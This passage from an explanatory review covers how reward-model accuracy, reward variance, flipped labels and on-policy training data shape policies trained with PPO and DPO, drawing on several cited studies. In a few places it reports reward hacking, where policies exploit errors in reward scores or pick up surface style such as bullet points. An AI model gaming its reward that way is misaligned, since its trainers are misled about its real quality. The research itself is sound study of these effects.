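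### More accurate reward models, similar policies

Ivison and colleagues then tried to improve the reward model. They trained a new one on a mixture of UltraFeedback and five other datasets, and trained 70-billion-parameter versions of both the original and the new model. They tested each reward model on RewardBench and by best-of-16 selection, in which the reward model picks the best of 16 answers from the SFT model. They then used each one to train the 13B policy with PPO on UltraFeedback's prompts.

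| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | GSM8K after PPO | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The mixture raised the 13B reward model's RewardBench score by almost 19 points, but the policy's average fell from 62.2 to 61.6. That drop is small enough to be due to chance. Still, one might have expected a reward model that ranks so many more pairs correctly to produce a clearly better policy.

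Part of the reason may be that the policy trained only on UltraFeedback's prompts, which the original reward model had already been trained on, so better rankings on other kinds of prompts could do little to help. In another experiment that supports this explanation, the policy trained on prompts from GSM8K's training set, and the best 70B reward model raised the GSM8K score from 46% to 62%. The 13B model trained on UltraFeedback did worse with any prompts other than UltraFeedback's.

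*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general explanation. A reward model's accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, while the update above depends on how far apart the scores are. The paper defines reward variance as the variance of the scores across the policy's own responses to a prompt. If this variance is close to zero, the policy hardly changes, however accurate the rankings are.

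For example, two reward models might score four possible responses as follows:

| Response | How often the policy writes it | True quality | Accurate reward model | Rough reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 20% | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.9 |
| Fair | 30% | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| Poor | 50% | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| Gibberish | almost never | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

The accurate model ranks all six pairs correctly, and the rough model ranks five correctly. But almost all of the accurate model's reward range separates gibberish from everything else, and the policy rarely writes gibberish. By the formula above, the policy's average quality at first rises about six times as fast with the rough model as with the accurate one.

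Razin and colleagues proved that as the reward variance falls, the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. They also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. The second proof shows only that such reward models exist, and it assumes a simplified policy that can adjust each response separately.

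Their experiments treated the scores of another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true rewards. They made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. A Pythia-2.8B policy improved much more slowly with this model than with less accurate ones. After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation depends heavily on the artificial reward model, and both correlations come from only a handful of reward models.

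Accuracy still matters in the long run. With an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell because the policy began to exploit errors in the scores (reward hacking). In another test, a public reward model with low accuracy had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest gain in its own score, but this did not carry over to the true reward.

Accuracy also matters more when a developer uses only the ranking. Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for picking the top answer from a set. The same reasoning applies to a reward model that picks the best and worst responses for DPO, because the DPO loss doesn't use the spacing between its scores. A reward model can therefore be excellent for labeling DPO pairs even if PPO training with it is slow.

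### Right for the wrong reason

Even a reward model that ranks benchmark pairs correctly may do so for reasons that fail on new responses. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write an explanation before choosing a response, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Their accuracy differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. The researchers used each one to train a Qwen3-8B policy in the same way. The reward rose steadily in both cases, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the benchmark scores of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

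Lai and colleagues then examined the explanations models gave for their correct choices. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's explanations missed the real reason, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. In their illustration, a reward model prefers a sympathetic reply to an unkind one because the sympathetic reply has bullet points. A policy trained on such scores could learn to add bullet points without becoming kinder. The exact percentages depend on Gemini-3-Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the others matched them. A model's explanation also may not reflect what drove its choice.

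As with DPO, accurate labels alone can't prevent such mistakes if the better response is usually also the one with bullet points.

More demanding tests of reward models better predict how the resulting policies perform. *RM-Bench* (2024) reused reward models and policies from Ivison and colleagues' project. Reward models that did better on its hard pairs, where the worse response has the more attractive style, produced policies with less bias towards style. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with 17 different reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual test, explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on the study's own benchmark explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports that its own benchmark predicts PPO results better than others do.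 In the last two cases, the benchmark's developers also chose the policy tests, so independent confirmation would be useful. But the results suggest that how much a reward model's accuracy matters depends on which pairs are used to measure it.

### Wrong labels in the reward model's data

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four datasets and trained four reward models of different sizes or versions on each. With 30% of the labels flipped, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy, and 13 of the 16 kept at least 90%.

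These percentages make the loss look smaller than it is, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A reward model that falls from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing.

Shen and colleagues found that flipping labels moved the predicted probabilities towards one half but seldom past it, as the formula for random flips predicts. This shrinkage doesn't affect accuracy, but it reduces the differences between scores, which makes PPO's updates smaller unless the developer rescales the scores or weakens the penalty.

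In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) found much larger losses in one dataset. They trained 3-billion-parameter Llama reward models on three datasets and tested them on RewardBench.

| Training data | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 83.9 | 69.4 | 60.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.8 | 70.2 | 66.5 |
| HH | 66.5 | 65.8 | 64.4 |

With the original labels, the carefully curated Skywork data led UltraFeedback by 12 points. Flipping 20% of the labels eliminated that lead, and at 40% Skywork came last. Skywork was the best dataset but tolerated noise the least, contrary to Shen and colleagues' suggestion that better datasets tolerate more. HH may have lost so little because its labels already contained many errors. Enough wrong labels can therefore cancel the whole advantage of a better dataset, although Skywork's advantage may have come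 from its labels and not its responses.

Few studies measure how flipped labels affect the final policy. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a policy trained with PPO had a win rate of 74.3% when the reward model was trained on unflipped data and 48.7% when 30% of the labels were flipped. With the noisy reward model, the policy also moved further from its starting point, and its score fell late in training, as measured by a separate reward model used as the standard.

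That is a drop of more than 25 points, although the reward model's accuracy probably fell much less. On held-out HH pairs, it fell from 68.1% to 66.5% at a 20% flip rate and to 60.0% at 40%. PPO can magnify small errors because the policy keeps generating new responses and training favours those with the highest scores, including ones the reward model overrates. DPO on a fixed dataset doesn't train on new responses. In the same study, a 20% flip rate lowered DPO's win rate on helpfulness only from 86.0% to 83.5%. These figures give no reason to think a reward model protects the policy from bad labels, but they don't prove that PPO is more sensitive to bad labels than DPO, because the flip rates and scoring differ.

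As with DPO, better training can recover much of the performance lost to wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues trained two reward models side by side, with each skipping the pairs on which the other had the highest loss. On HH with 40% flipped labels, this raised RewardBench accuracy from 64.4% to 74.4%.

They also trained a reward model on only the half of HH with the lowest loss. In the harmlessness test, the resulting policy won 64.3% of its comparisons and lost 17.7%, while the policy based on all of HH won 40.3% and lost 20.7%. Some of the high-loss pairs had plainly bad labels, such as one whose chosen response explains how to steal a neighbour's jewellery. But low-loss pairs are also easier, so the gain may come partly from wider quality gaps between responses.

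### Does the reward model need the policy's own responses?

Razin and colleagues' main experiment also tested this question. They trained five reward models on the same UltraFeedback prompts, replacing different shares of the dataset's pairs with pairs the policy had written before PPO-style training. ArmoRM labelled every pair, so all the labels were correct by the study's standard.

| On-policy pairs in the training data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
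|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the policy's responses | 58.7 | 61.6 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses | 76.2 | 75.4 | 75.8 | 73.2 | 63.0 |
| Reward variance | 0.314 | 0.438 | 0.555 | 0.616 | 0.630 |

Training the reward model only on on-policy pairs raised its accuracy on the policy's responses by 7.3 points and doubled the reward variance, but lowered its accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses by 13 points. An even mixture gave most of the benefit with almost no loss. Reward models that were accurate only on UltraFeedback's responses were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking.

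The policy was a small Pythia model, so its responses were almost certainly worse than most of UltraFeedback's. Training the reward model on worse responses made it better for this policy, because they were the kind of responses it would have to score. Accuracy and variance rose together, so the experiment can't show which one produced the benefit.

The contrast between the two responses seems to matter less when a reward model is trained first than in DPO. Shen and colleagues compared training on dissimilar pairs with training on the same number of random pairs. They found little difference in accuracy for reward models with at least a billion parameters, but they didn't train any policies.

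Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that results could get significantly worse when the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages. A developer therefore can't choose a reward model by leaderboard rank alone.

### What carries over from DPO

Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. This probably doesn't hold in the same form when a reward model is trained first, because the policy doesn't train directly on those responses. The reward model needs training responses that cover what the policy writes now and what it may write as it improves. Excellent responses from other models could still help later in training, when the policy's responses no longer resemble its early ones.

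Label accuracy probably matters at least as much when a reward model is trained first as it does in DPO. A few random label errors barely change the reward model's rankings, but PPO can exploit whatever errors remain, and errors that favour a style or a topic affect every prompt. The evidence from trained policies is limited, coming mainly from one simulation with a small model and a single rate of flipped labels.

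The test proposed earlier, which crosses good and poor responses with accurate and inaccurate labels, would work here too if each resulting reward model were used to train the same policy. Razin and colleagues varied the responses and kept the labels correct, while Zhang and colleagues varied the labels and kept the responses fixed. Their policies, datasets and measures differ too much to compare the two effects.
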